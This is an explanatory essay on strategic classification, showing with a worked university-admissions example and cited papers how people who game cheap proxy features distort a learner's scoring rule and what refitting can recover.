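# Proxy features and gaming: how agents who change cheap features mislead a learner, and what the learner can still recover

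## What does it mean to game a learner through proxy features?

Banks, insurers, employers and universities use statistical models to score people, and people who know what goes into a score can often change some of those inputs. Gaming through proxy features means changing something that raises the score but has no effect on the outcome the model is meant to predict. This makes the institution's predictions less accurate. It also changes the data the institution will use to fit its next model, sometimes for the worse and sometimes for the better.

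*Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2021) describes a university whose records show that a student's high-school grades and the make of car the parents drove to the visit day both predict success there. Doing well in high school helps cause success at university, but the car has no effect and predicts success only because it is correlated with things that do. If the university gives the car some weight in admissions, families have a reason to rent an expensive one for the day.

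Each applicant has two features, x(1) for grades and x(2) for the car, on a scale where zero is the average applicant. University success is y = β\*(1)x(1) + β\*(2)x(2) plus noise, where β\* stands for the true coefficients. Before anyone reacts to the admissions rule, each applicant's two features are equal, and each applicant has a budget B of 1 for changing them.

| | Grades (feature 1) | Parents' car (feature 2) |
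|---|---|---|
| True coefficient β\* | 1 | 0 |
| Cost c(k) of moving the feature by one unit | 10 | 1 |
| Movement that a budget of 1 buys | 0.1 | 1 |

The coefficients follow an example in Bechavod and colleagues' paper, as does the assumption that the two features are equal. The costs and the budget are invented for illustration, and the words "own calculation" mark results worked out from them.

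The applicants are the *agents*, though an agent can also be a firm or a software system. One example in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) is a website whose owners tune it to climb a search engine's rankings. The university is the *learner*, meaning whoever fits a model to agents' features and outcomes and posts it as a scoring rule. Success at university is the *outcome*, which machine-learning papers also call the label. The coefficients β̂ that the university currently uses are the *posted rule*, and an applicant's score is β̂(1)x(1) + β̂(2)x(2).

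Grades are a *meaningful feature*. Changing them changes the outcome, so their true coefficient is not zero. The car is a *proxy feature*. Its true coefficient is zero, and it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with a meaningful feature. Shoe size presumably has a true coefficient of zero too, but it doesn't predict the outcome, so no sensible rule would reward it. The *manipulation cost* is the money or effort it takes an agent to change a feature by a given amount. An agent's *baseline features* are the ones it has before responding to any rule, and its *best response* is the feature change that benefits it most, given the posted rule and the agent's manipulation costs.

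### The order of play

Most models of the problem share a sequence of moves:

1. The learner posts a rule β̂.
2. Agents arrive with their baseline features x, which the learner cannot see, and read the rule.
3. Each agent changes its features from x to x + Δ, within its budget.
4. The learner observes the changed features and scores the agents on them.
5. The learner observes the outcomes, and may fit the model again and post a new rule.

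Podimata's (2025) survey, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, describes this as a Stackelberg game, in which one side publicly commits to a move and the other then responds. In Bechavod and colleagues' version, the learner updates only after a whole batch of agents has passed, using all the data gathered so far. This update is called *refitting*, or retraining, which means estimating the model again on data that agents produced in response to earlier rules. Bechavod and colleagues show that refitting can lead to *recovery*, which means estimating a feature's true coefficient correctly, including when it is zero. This can happen because an applicant who changes only the car breaks the correlation between cars and grades.

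Papers disagree about whether the outcome in step 5 depends on the agent's changed features or the original ones. In the university example it depends on the changed features, so an applicant who really raises her grades will do better at university. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) instead defines accuracy against the original features. Nothing an agent does in that model can change the correct answer, so every response is gaming by construction.

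The assumption that agents can read the rule is also usually too strong. Podimata notes that agents seldom have full information about the rules that decide their cases. But a learner cannot count on keeping the rule secret. Hardt and colleagues point out that information about a rule may leak, that outsiders can often infer the rule from the decisions they observe, and that regulation sometimes requires disclosure. A model also need not assume that every agent responds, and in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020) let only a fraction of agents change their features.

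### Why a proxy earns weight in the first place

The learner in these models usually fits its rule by least squares. For each candidate pair of coefficients, it predicts every past student's outcome, squares the difference between the predicted and actual outcomes, and adds up the squares. Squaring makes overestimates and underestimates count equally and gives large errors the most weight. The learner then chooses the pair with the smallest total, without using any information about what causes what.

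For a past student with 0.4 on both features, the true rule (1, 0) predicts 0.4. So do (0, 1), which ignores grades, and (0.5, 0.5). As Bechavod and colleagues show, every rule of the form (α, 1 − α) gives every past student the same score as the true rule. The total of squared gaps is therefore the same for all these rules, and the learner cannot tell them apart however much ungamed data it has. It needs a convention for breaking the tie. A common one is to choose the rule whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares, which here is (0.5, 0.5) (own calculation). The university then gives half its weight to cars, even though it has made no statistical mistake.

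Exact equality between two features is an extreme case. If cars were only loosely correlated with grades, and the university recorded everything that matters for success, the car's coefficient would approach zero in a large enough sample. Real learners have limited samples and seldom record every cause. Shavit and colleagues recall the standard result that a regression that omits a cause gives weight to visible features correlated with it. If the university had no grades on file, least squares on cars alone would give the car a coefficient of 1 (own calculation), and the rule would predict well as long as nobody rented a car.

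Hardt and colleagues give an example closer to real data. Studies find that the number of books in the parents' household correlates highly with a child's success at school, so this number should be useful to an admissions model. But books are fairly cheap, and parents who know that the model uses the number can buy many books that nobody reads.

### Gaming, improvement and falsification

Suppose the university posts the weights (0.5, 0.5) and an applicant has baseline features (0.4, 0.4). Her score and expected outcome are both 0.4. If she spends her budget on the car, her features become (0.4, 1.4), her score rises to 0.9 and her expected outcome stays at 0.4. If she spends it on grades, her features become (0.5, 0.4), her score rises to 0.45 and her expected outcome rises to 0.5 (own calculation). Renting the car is *gaming*, which means raising the score by changing a feature that doesn't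 affect the outcome. Studying is *improvement* because it raises the score by changing a meaningful feature, so the outcome rises too.

She might also forge her transcript. This is *falsification*, misreporting a feature without changing it. Renting a car is different, because the rented car really is in the car park. Hardt and colleagues' definition of gaming excludes falsification, since it covers only methods that are neither dishonest nor against the rules. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) describes a real case from 1989, in which a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who wanted a better performance rating, gave her students the answers to questions on a statewide test of basic skills. The scores were meant to show what the students knew, but the answers taught them next to nothing.

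The distinction between falsifying a feature and really changing it matters for learning as well as for ethics. Misreporting a feature cannot change the outcome, whichever feature it is. Forged grades therefore look just like a proxy to the learner, because the recorded grades rise and the outcome stays the same. Bechavod and colleagues limit their results to real changes for this reason.

Whether a real change counts as gaming or improvement depends on its causal effect, or as Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) put it in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, on what the person's outcome would have been had she changed her features in this way. They give the example of a software company that scores job applicants partly on their contributions to open-source projects. An applicant who contributes more to raise her score is gaming if skilled engineers simply tend to contribute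 more, but improving if contributing makes people more skilled. Shavit and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which insurers charge less to drivers who have taken a driving course. Careful people may sign up for such courses, or the courses may make people careful, and the data used to fit the model may look alike in both cases.

Whether a change counts as gaming also depends on which outcome the learner chooses to predict. Podimata lists test-preparation courses as one way applicants adapt. Such a course might teach pacing, question formats and when to guess. If a university uses the test score to predict marks in laboratory work, taking the course is gaming, because it raises the score but not the marks. The same course is improvement if a professional body is predicting results in a later timed exam of the same format, because the skill carries over. Taking a course that hands out leaked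 answers is falsification, because the resulting scores misrepresent what the students can do.

A rule that rests on a proxy does not always produce gaming, either. Miller and colleagues construct a case in which the rule uses only a non-causal feature, yet agents improve because changing the proxy together with a real cause is easier than changing the proxy alone. The university example has no such link, since a family can rent a car without anyone studying more. Miller and colleagues add that the words carry a moral judgement, usually from the standpoint of whoever runs the system. An applicant may have good reasons to game a rule she had no say in.

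Gaming can also be wasteful without doing much harm to the ranking. An Education Next article on performance pay for schools considers a testing programme that leads every school to spend three weeks on test preparation. Differences in scores should still track differences in achievement, but pupils lose three weeks to activities that build few lasting skills. In the university example, if every applicant buys one unit of car, every score rises by 0.5 and the ranking stays the same (own calculation). Each family has spent its budget without changing the ranking, and a university that uses the scores as forecasts will now overestimate every applicant by half a unit. The ranking becomes less accurate when agents differ in how easily they can game. In Frankel and Kartik's model, agents differ in this way, so a high observed value may come from an agent who is good or from one who is good at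 gaming.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

The general warning predates the machine-learning literature. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure" is put on it "for control purposes". The paper was about British monetary policy and was published by the Reserve Bank of Australia, according to *Lifetime achievement*, Central Banking's profile of him. Marilyn Strathern's better-known version, from 1997, is that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Goodhart's wording fits the university example more closely, because the regularity is that cars and success go together, and the pressure comes from the posted rule. Frankel and Kartik likewise read "control purposes" as using an estimate to decide who gets what.

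*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways in which the relationship between a goal and a measure can break down. It uses "proxy" for the whole measure, while here the term refers to a single feature within it. In the regressional variant, selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its noise, so the top scorers are predictably worse than their scores. In the extremal variant, selection pushes cases into a region where the relationship seen in ordinary cases no longer holds. In the causal variant, the regulator's own intervention destroys the relationship, and in the adversarial variant, an agent with goals different from the regulator's destroys it.

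Gaming through proxy features is adversarial, and more specifically it matches what Manheim and Garrabrant call the normal cobra effect, after a story from colonial India in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. The regulator ties a reward to a measure, and agents then change a cause of the measure that the regulator had not observed or that had previously been constant. Car rental is such a cause, because families had no reason to rent a car for the visit until the university rewarded it. Gaming also partly fits the extremal variant, since each baseline applicant's car value equals their grades value, and renting a car creates a combination for which the university has no records. The regressional variant is separate because it would affect any noisy score even if no applicant changed anything.

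Computer scientists mostly study this problem under the name strategic classification. The research began with Hardt and colleagues and remains active. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can find even a locally optimal rule in general. Economists had studied the problem earlier, in work on signalling and multitask incentives. Michael Spence's 1973 signalling model implies that manipulation need not destroy information if better agents always find the rewarded action easier. Holmstrom and Milgrom studied what happens to a worker's other duties when pay depends on the few that an employer can measure. Their employer knows how effort turns into results, whereas the university has to estimate this from applicants who have already read the rule.

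## Why do agents put their effort into the cheapest proxy?

An applicant who reads the posted rule knows each feature's weight in her score and what it would cost her to change that feature. She compares only these two things, because her score doesn't depend on whether the change would also make her a better student. How strongly the comparison favours the car depends on how her costs grow as she moves a feature further, and most models make one of two assumptions about that.

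### When each unit costs the same

Bechavod and colleagues give every agent a budget B. Raising or lowering feature k by one unit uses a fixed amount c(k) of that budget. The agent picks the changes Δ(k) that maximise the sum of β̂(k)Δ(k) over all features, while keeping the sum of c(k)|Δ(k)| within B.

An agent who spends an amount b on feature k moves it by b/c(k). If she moves it in the direction the rule rewards, her score rises by b|β̂(k)|/c(k). Each unit of money therefore buys |β̂(k)|/c(k) points, however much she has already spent on that feature. If one feature has the highest rate, money spent on any other would raise her score less, so she spends her whole budget B on that feature, moving it by B/c(k), and leaves the others unchanged. If several features tie for the highest rate, Bechavod and colleagues assume she chooses one of them.

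Under the posted rule (0.5, 0.5), each unit of budget adds 0.5 points if spent on the car and 0.05 if spent on grades, so every applicant rents one unit of car and nobody studies. Applicants would put their budget into grades only if β̂(1)/10 exceeded β̂(2), meaning that the weight on grades was more than ten times the weight on the car. If the two weights add up to 1, grades need a weight of more than about 0.91. Even under a rule of (0.9, 0.1), a unit of budget adds 0.1 points through the car and only 0.09 through grades, so applicants still spend the whole budget on cars (own calculation).

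The true coefficients β\* do not appear in this solution. Agents have no preference for proxies themselves and choose them when they are cheap. If grades cost 1 and cars cost 10, the same rule would make every applicant study. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) explicitly assumes that gaming is cheaper than improvement. This common assumption is plausible for cars and grades, but it need not hold for every pair of features a learner might use.

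Baseline features don't appear in the solution either, so a weak applicant and a strong one make the same change if they have the same costs. Applicants with different costs may make different changes. Bechavod and colleagues draw each agent's prices and budget from a distribution that the learner doesn't know. Suppose one applicant lives so far from any rental firm that a unit of car costs her family 20. Each unit of budget then adds 0.025 points if spent on the car and still adds 0.05 if spent on grades, so she studies under the same rule that leads her classmates to rent cars (own calculation).

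### When each further unit costs more

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) assumes quadratic costs and no budget. Moving feature k by Δ(k) costs ½c(k)Δ(k)², and the agent maximises her score minus her costs, both measured in the same unit. Moving feature k slightly further raises her score by β̂(k) per unit and her costs by c(k)Δ(k) per unit. She stops when the two are equal, at Δ(k) = β̂(k)/c(k). For all features at once, Δ = C⁻¹β̂, where C is the diagonal matrix of the costs c(k).

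With the cost numbers 10 and 1 and the rule (0.5, 0.5), an applicant raises her grades by 0.05 and her car by 0.5. (The numbers now measure how steeply the price climbs, so a full unit of car costs 0.5 rather than 1.) She changes both features, but 91 per cent of what she spends still goes on the car (own calculation). The two assumptions differ more when the rule leans towards grades:

| Posted rule (grades, car) | Change in grades and car, fixed prices and a budget of 1 | Change in grades and car, quadratic costs |
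|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 and 1 | 0.05 and 0.5 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0 and 1 | 0.09 and 0.1 |
| (0.95, 0.05) | 0.1 and 0 | 0.095 and 0.05 |

This comparison is my own calculation. With fixed prices, applicants don't respond as the university shifts weight from cars to grades until grades count more than ten times as much as cars, and then they all switch to studying. With quadratic costs, each shift in the weights produces a proportionate shift in behaviour. When the weights are 0.9 on grades and 0.1 on cars, an applicant with quadratic costs already spends most of her money on studying, while one facing fixed prices still spends all of hers on the car.

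Agents put all their effort into one feature when each further unit of change costs the same, because the feature that gains them the most for the first pound still gains them the most for the last. If the cost per unit rises with distance, the first small move in any feature costs almost nothing, so every feature with some weight is worth moving a little, and going further in one soon gains less per pound than starting on another. A budget does not change this. An applicant with quadratic costs who had to spend exactly 1 would move her grades by 0.13 and her car by 1.35, in the same ratio of one to ten as without a budget. Constant unit costs do require a budget, because without one an agent would move without limit if the gain per unit exceeded the cost, and would not move at all if it fell short (own calculation).

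Real costs probably lie somewhere between the two. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) divided the budget into three steps for the human-subject experiments in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*. The cost of changing a feature was constant within each step but differed from one step to the next. One feature therefore gives the best return within a step, but putting the whole budget into one feature is no longer optimal.

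Björkegren and colleagues' matrix can also have off-diagonal entries, which describe how changing one feature affects the cost of changing another. Suppose the family can't spend the same money on both a car and a tutor, so each unit of car adds 1 to the cost of the next unit of grades, and vice versa. At 0.5 units of car, the first improvement in grades then costs 0.5 per unit, which equals the rule's reward for it. So the applicant rents the same car as before and does no studying (own calculation).

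People also differ in how easily they can game the learner. Björkegren and colleagues divide the whole cost matrix by a number for each person's gaming ability, which might be high for someone with technical skill or spare time. A person with twice the ability moves every feature twice as far, in the same proportions. Bechavod and colleagues allow broader differences, since their agents may disagree about which feature gives the most gain for the effort. Björkegren and colleagues estimated costs of their kind for phone users in a field experiment in Kenya.

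### Actions that move several features at once

In practice, the applicant's actions often change several features at once, though so far we have assumed she can change each one separately. Shavit and colleagues describe these effects with an *effort conversion matrix* M, in which each column lists how much one unit of effort on a given action changes each feature. In their example, a driver who buys a new car improves the safety rating that an insurer sees but also raises the amount the insurer would pay after a crash.

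An agent who takes actions a changes her features by Ma. Suppose she maximizes her score minus half the sum of her squared actions. If the learner can see every feature, the agent's best choice is a = Mᵀβ̂, which sets each action equal to the score that one unit of it adds through all the features it changes. Her features then change by MMᵀβ̂. The matrix MMᵀ replaces C⁻¹ from the previous model, which is the special case where each action changes one feature.

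Gaming can lower the outcome itself when it has side effects. Suppose an applicant can pay for a car only by taking a weekend job, and each unit of effort on the job adds 1 to her car feature and takes 0.1 off her grades. Under the rule (0.5, 0.5), a unit of effort is worth 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 points, so she puts in 0.45 units. Her car feature rises by 0.45, her grades fall by 0.045, and her expected success at university falls with them (own calculation). If she could have rented the car instead, her expected success would not have changed. The opposite happens in Miller and colleagues' case, where the easiest way to change the proxy also changes a real cause of the outcome.

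### Efforts that no rule can induce

A university that knew how hard it was for applicants to change each feature could get them to study by weighting grades more than ten times as heavily as the car. But in some cases no choice of weights works, and Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) worked out exactly when in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*

Their agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions. Each action contributes to one or more features at a given rate, and each feature rises with the sum of its contributions, possibly with diminishing returns. The evaluator sees only the features. Their main example is a teacher who grades a test and homework. A student can cheat on the test, copy the homework from the internet, or study, and only studying helps with both.

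Suppose an hour of studying adds 1 point to the test and 1 to the homework, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework. A student who gives up an hour of studying can replace it with 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying. Her marks stay the same, and she can use the remaining 20 minutes to raise them. She can do this under any grading scheme, so no weighting of the two marks will get her to study. A more complicated formula won't either, as long as it never lowers the grade of a student whose marks have both gone up (Kleinberg and Raghavan's argument, with my own numbers).

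Suppose instead that an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark and the other numbers stay the same. Cheating is still the fastest way to raise the test mark, and copying the fastest way to raise the homework mark. But matching an hour of studying now takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, 80 minutes in all. If the test and the homework each count for half, and marks rise in proportion to effort, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the final grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5. The teacher has to keep the weights balanced, because if the test counts for 80 per cent, an hour of cheating adds 2.4 points and the student goes back to it (own calculation).

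Kleinberg and Raghavan turn the swap into a general test. For any action, find the smallest total effort, spread over any actions, that matches one unit of it on every feature. If the total is below 1, no rule that rewards higher features can induce the action. If it equals 1, a weighted sum of the features is enough to induce it. The first half of the proof is the argument about the student with 20 minutes to spare. The second half uses the duality theorem of linear programming, which pairs the problem of finding the substitute that takes the least effort with a second problem whose unknowns are weights on the features. When no substitute takes less effort than the action itself, the solution to the second problem gives the weights the evaluator needs.

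The test doesn't depend on the size of the budget or on how quickly returns diminish, although the right weights do. It also applies to mixtures of actions, and sometimes no rule can induce a mixture even though rules can induce each action alone. Suppose a teacher wants pupils to do laboratory practice, which adds 3 points an hour to a practical mark, and to write essays, which adds 3 points an hour to a written mark. Memorising stock answers adds 2 points an hour to both. A teacher who counts only the practical mark gets laboratory practice, and one who counts only the written mark gets essays. No rule gets both, because an hour split equally between them adds 1.5 points to each mark, and memorising does the same in only 45 minutes (own numbers, adapted from a construction in their proofs). With many actions, choosing the best mixture that a rule can induce is computationally hard in general.

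In the university example, studying passes the test because renting a car does nothing for grades. Forgery would change that. If forging a unit of grades took 1 unit of effort and earning it took 10, applicants could replace any amount of studying with a tenth of the effort, and moving weight from cars to grades would only lead them to forge grades instead of renting cars (own calculation). Since reweighting wouldn't help, the university would have to make forgery harder or add a feature that studying raises and forgery doesn't. Kleinberg and Raghavan suggest the second remedy for a review site. A restaurant can pay for good reviews or pay people to check in, but better food brings both good reviews and more visitors, so a ranking that balances the two measures gives the owner more reason to cook well.

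The result assumes that the evaluator knows every conversion rate and faces a single agent, or many agents with identical rates. It also assumes that there is no outcome to predict and nothing to learn from data. A university that doesn't yet know whether cars matter can't use the test to choose its weights, because it doesn't know which effort it wants.

### When there is a pass mark

In the models above, a higher score always benefits the agent. But admission is usually a yes-or-no decision, and an applicant gains nothing from scoring above the threshold. Ebrahimi and colleagues work out the agent's best response to such a rule. If each feature takes a fixed amount of effort per unit of change, the agent still picks the feature that raises her score most per unit of effort. However, she changes it only enough to reach the threshold, and only if her effort budget allows it.

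Suppose the university posts (0.5, 0.5) and admits everyone with a score of at least 1. An applicant with a budget of 1 can raise her score by at most 0.5 points, by spending it all on renting the car. An applicant who starts at 1.2 does nothing because she is already in. One who starts at 0.9 rents 0.2 units of car and one who starts at 0.5 rents a full unit, and both reach exactly 1. An applicant who starts at 0.4 could only reach 0.9, which would not get her in, so she spends nothing. Everyone who started between 0.5 and 1 now has the same score (own calculation).

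The pass mark therefore affects which agents move and how far, but not how they divide their effort between features. With quadratic costs, Ebrahimi and colleagues also find a band of agents below the mark who move, and these agents split their effort in the same proportions as before. An applicant 0.1 short of the mark would add about 0.02 to her grades and 0.18 to her car (own calculation). Applicants also move only if admission is worth the cost, so one who values it at 0.3 will spend at most 0.3. That raises her score by up to 0.15 points, so she moves only if she starts at 0.85 or above.

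Kleinberg and Raghavan left open which rules work best when the result can only be pass or fail, and *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies this case. Its agents aim to pass with reasonably high probability rather than maximise a score. Their costs need not be linear, and they may not fully know the rule or how the features affect one another.

Huang and colleagues study a series of levels with increasing pass marks, where an agent can move up, move down or stay at the same level after each test. Gaming and real improvement raise the observed feature equally, but gaming takes less effort, so an agent who looks only at the next test always games. In the case they concentrate on, an agent at a given level makes an effort only if her true attribute lies within a certain interval below a target, and she then raises it to exactly that target.

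Agents who plan over several tests can do better by improving than by gaming, because improvement lasts and gaming doesn't. Suppose an agent wants to show a level of 10 at every test, each unit of improvement takes 3 units of effort, each unit of gaming takes 1, and a tenth of any real skill fades between tests. Someone with no skill spends 10 units of effort on faking it at each test. Someone who builds the skill spends 30 before the first test and 3 before each later one to replace what has faded, so her total effort is lower from the fourth test on (own calculation, ignoring chance and discounting). Huang and colleagues derive conditions under which never gaming beats never improving over the long run, using pass marks that rise in steps small enough to keep the next one within reach. They also find sequences of tests under which gaming stays the better policy and completely unqualified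 people reach very high levels. The learner influences the choice here through the spacing of the marks, and only for people who expect to be tested repeatedly.

### Agents who misjudge the rule

Every result so far assumes that agents calculate correctly. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' model, agents still optimize, but they may misperceive the weights. With fixed prices, a small error can shift an agent's whole budget from one feature to another. Under a rule of (0.92, 0.08), studying raises an applicant's score by 0.092 per unit of budget, and renting a car raises it by 0.08, so studying is the better choice. An applicant who believes the weights are (0.88, 0.12) rents the car instead (own calculation). In their user study, people tended to underrate the most important feature and overrate the least important one, more so when the weights were lopsided. A university that tries to prevent gaming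 by leaving only a little weight on the car may therefore fail, because applicants may overrate that weight.

When there is a pass mark, misreading the rule also affects how much effort people make. With the same mark of 1 and rule (0.5, 0.5) as before, an applicant who starts at 0.7 rents half a unit if she thinks the car's weight is 0.6, and ends just short at 0.95. If she thinks it is 0.4, she rents three quarters of a unit and overshoots. An applicant who starts at 0.55 and thinks the weight is 0.4 decides the mark is out of reach and doesn't try, although she could have reached it (own calculation). Such errors make agents worse at gaming, but Ebrahimi and colleagues show that they can also hurt the learner, when qualified people stop short or give up while unqualified people overshoot and get in.

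Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, move further from exact best response by building the agent from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose under risk. Their agents don't see the rule. They form a belief about their chance of acceptance from past results, and then depart from the standard calculation in the following ways:

- They count losses, including the cost of changing their features, more heavily than gains. The default factor in the experiments is 2.25.
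- They distort probabilities. At the default setting, a 5 per cent chance of acceptance carries about the weight of an 11 per cent chance (own calculation).
- They judge results against a rough idea of where they already stand, which differs from person to person.

Whether an agent changes her features at all now depends on more than price and budget. Suppose the university wants applicants whose baseline score is at least 1. It expects them to rent cars, so it sets the pass mark at 1.5. An applicant who starts at 1.1 needs 0.8 units of car, which cost 0.8. If admission is worth 1 to her, renting is worthwhile on an exact calculation. But if she counts the cost 2.25 times over, it feels like 1.8, so she doesn't rent. The university then rejects her, although her baseline score is high enough (own calculation, using only the first of the three departures). Lv and colleagues call this *over-defense*.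 They use *under-defense* for the opposite error, when fear of rejection or a distorted view of their chances makes agents go further than an exact calculation would justify, past the point the learner had guarded against.

They then trained classifiers on five real datasets and one synthetic one. A classifier built for exactly rational agents lost between 5.5 and 8.4 percentage points of accuracy when tested on behavioural agents instead. On Adult, a standard set of census records, its accuracy fell from 78.5 to 72.4 per cent. A classifier built for behavioural agents scored 81.5 per cent on them in the same data, but only 75.3 per cent on rational ones, so wrongly assuming either kind of agent can reduce accuracy.

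The experiments used simulated agents whose behavior followed the same kind of psychology that the second classifier had been trained to expect. The classifier's advantage therefore measures how much a correct model of the agents helps if people behave this way. The experiments don't show how closely real applicants do. Loss aversion would also discourage studying at least as much as renting a car. If applicants weigh every cost 2.25 times as heavily, improving their grades still costs ten times as much as renting the car, so those who decide to change something have the same reason as before to choose the car.

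## How does gaming mislead the fitted model, and does refitting correct it?

Applicants who rent cars instead of studying cause the university different problems at different stages. Before anyone games, the university may not be able to tell a good rule from a bad one using its records. Once it posts a rule that rewards cars, applicants rent them and its predictions come out too high. Records from these applicants can also distort the next fit. Refitting every year corrects some of these errors, but it can take many rounds, and under some conditions the university never settles on a rule.

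### Before gaming, good and bad rules fit equally well

Least squares can't distinguish between the rules (α, 1 − α), because each past student gets the same score under all of them. The usual check on a fitted model doesn't help the university either. If it set aside a fifth of its past students, fitted the model on the rest and tested it on that fifth, every rule of this form would pass, because those students hadn't gamed either.

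The predictions are as accurate as they can be at this stage. But applicants will respond differently to different rules, and old records contain no information about how.

### Once the rule is posted, scores rise faster than outcomes

Suppose the university posts weights (α, 1 − α) on grades and car, and an applicant whose baseline value is s on both features raises her car feature by Δ. Her score rises to s + (1 − α)Δ while her expected outcome stays at s, so the prediction is too high by (1 − α)Δ. With a budget of 1, she raises her car feature by 1. The university then overestimates her outcome by 0.1 under (0.9, 0.1), by 0.5 under (0.5, 0.5) and by 0.9 under (0.1, 0.9), although all three rules fitted the old records equally well. If α is above about 0.91, she studies instead. Her grades and her outcome both rise by 0.1, but her score rises by only 0.1α, so the prediction is too low by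 less than 0.01 (own calculation).

In general, changing the features adds the sum of (β̂(k) − β\*(k))Δ(k) over all features k to the prediction error. A feature contributes to this added error only if its coefficient is wrong and someone changes the feature.

With quadratic costs, the agent moves feature k by Δ(k) = β̂(k)/c(k). Each unit of movement adds β̂(k) to her score, so the predicted rise is the sum of β̂(k)²/c(k) over all features. Features with negative weights also raise the score, because agents lower them. Doubling every weight quadruples the predicted rise, and dividing c(k) by ten multiplies feature k's contribution by ten. The true rise in the outcome is the sum of β\*(k)β̂(k)/c(k). With fitted weights of (0.5, 0.5) and cost numbers of 10 for grades and 1 for the car, the score rises by 0.275, of which 0.025 comes from grades and 0.25 from the car. The outcome rises by 0.05,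 so the prediction is too high by 0.225 (own calculation).

Shavit and colleagues show how this error combines with the ordinary error of a fitted model. They call the expected squared error of the posted rule its *prediction risk*. Apart from noise in the outcome, an agent's prediction error is (β̂ − β\*)·x from her baseline features plus (β̂ − β\*)·Δ from her changes, where the dot means multiplying feature by feature and adding up. Squaring the sum produces two squares and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero if the changes are uncorrelated with the baseline features and those features average zero, which leaves

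prediction risk = E[((β̂ − β\*)·x)²] + E[((β̂ − β\*)·Δ)²] + a constant.

The first term is the rule's error on people who haven't gamed, and the second is its error about the effect of gaming. For (0.5, 0.5) with fixed prices, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.25. If only one applicant in five responds to the rule, the second term falls to 0.05 (own calculation).

A learner that fits its model to old records minimises the first term and ignores the second. In the university example, it could have made the second term zero without increasing the first, by choosing (1, 0) from among the tied rules. If the car is the only feature on file, no rule makes both terms zero. Suppose baseline values have a variance of 1, every applicant rents one unit of car, and the university gives the car a coefficient b with no intercept. The two terms are then (1 − b)² and b². Setting b = 1 fits the old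 records perfectly but gives a total error of 1, the same as ignoring the car and predicting the average for everyone. The total error is lowest at b = 0.5, where it is 0.5 (own calculation).

### Gamed records can distort the next fit

The university can do better than this compromise if it waits for the outcomes and refits the model with an intercept. Every recorded car value is now one unit above its baseline, so least squares gives a slope of 1, as before, and an intercept of −1, and the predictions are exact again. Applicants respond only to the slope, so next year's applicants again rent cars one unit above their baseline and the new rule stays accurate (own calculation). Björkegren and colleagues likewise find in their model that if everyone has the same gaming ability, manipulation shifts everyone's behaviour equally and doesn't reduce predictive performance, though people still spend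 effort on it.

However, accurate predictions don't show that the rule is good. Suppose the university records both features, everyone rents one unit of car, and the university refits with an intercept on that year's records alone. Every rule (α, 1 − α) with an intercept of −(1 − α) fits perfectly, so the tie remains. The university could keep (0.5, 0.5) with an intercept of −0.5 indefinitely, predicting every applicant correctly while every family rented a car and nobody studied (own calculation). Adding the older, ungamed records would break the tie, because they contain students with the same grades and outcomes but lower car values. Bechavod and colleagues' recovery results build on comparisons of this kind.

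Gaming does more damage when some families change the feature more than others. Suppose the university sees only the car, and baseline values again have a variance of 1. Half the families pay 1 per unit of car, and the other half, who live far from a rental firm, pay 4. With a budget of 1, each family in the first group moves the car feature by 1, and each family in the second moves it by 0.25. A family's group is unrelated to how good the student is.

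The least-squares slope is the covariance of recorded car values with outcomes, divided by the variance of the recorded values. The covariance is still 1, because the amount of gaming is unrelated to the outcome. But the amount of gaming varies around its average of 0.625, which adds 0.375², or about 0.14, to the variance of the recorded values. The slope therefore falls from 1 to 1/1.14, or about 0.88, and the intercept becomes about −0.55.

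Statisticians call this shrinkage *attenuation*, and it occurs whenever a predictor contains unrelated noise. The slope of 0.88 is still the best fit for those records, but the university has lost information. Before gaming, the car explained all the variance in outcomes except the noise in them, whereas now about 12 per cent of the variance is unexplained. Two average applicants, one from each group, get predictions of 0.33 and −0.33 although both have an expected outcome of 0 (own calculation).

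Frankel and Kartik describe information of this kind as *muddled*, because the agent's baseline and her gaming ability are mixed in one recorded value. The damage depends on how the two are related. They suggest that the relation is positive for admission tests, because a better-off background helps with both school preparation and test coaching. For sellers on a shopping platform they expect it to be negative, because sellers who pay for fake reviews may also cut corners on quality. Their regression formula gives these results for the car example, if the amounts gamed are as before but correlate with the baseline:

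| Correlation between baseline and amount gamed | Slope after refitting | Share of outcome variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 7% |
| 0 | 0.88 | 12% |
| −0.5 | 1.06 | 14% |

The change in slope is a poor measure of how much information the university loses (own calculation). The slope falls furthest in the first row, where the university loses the least information, because the students who rent bigger cars tend to be the better ones anyway. In the last row the slope rises, yet the university loses the most information. Gaming can also improve prediction slightly. Björkegren and colleagues constructed a simulation in which gaming ability was related to the outcome, and the average squared error of an ordinary least-squares rule fell from 8.724 without manipulation to 8.720 with it.

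### Refitting can overshoot

In the fixed-price example, one refit is enough. Families spend their whole budget on the car as long as its slope is positive, so a lower slope doesn't change what they do. With quadratic costs, the amount of gaming depends on the slope, so every refit changes the behaviour that the next one has to fit.

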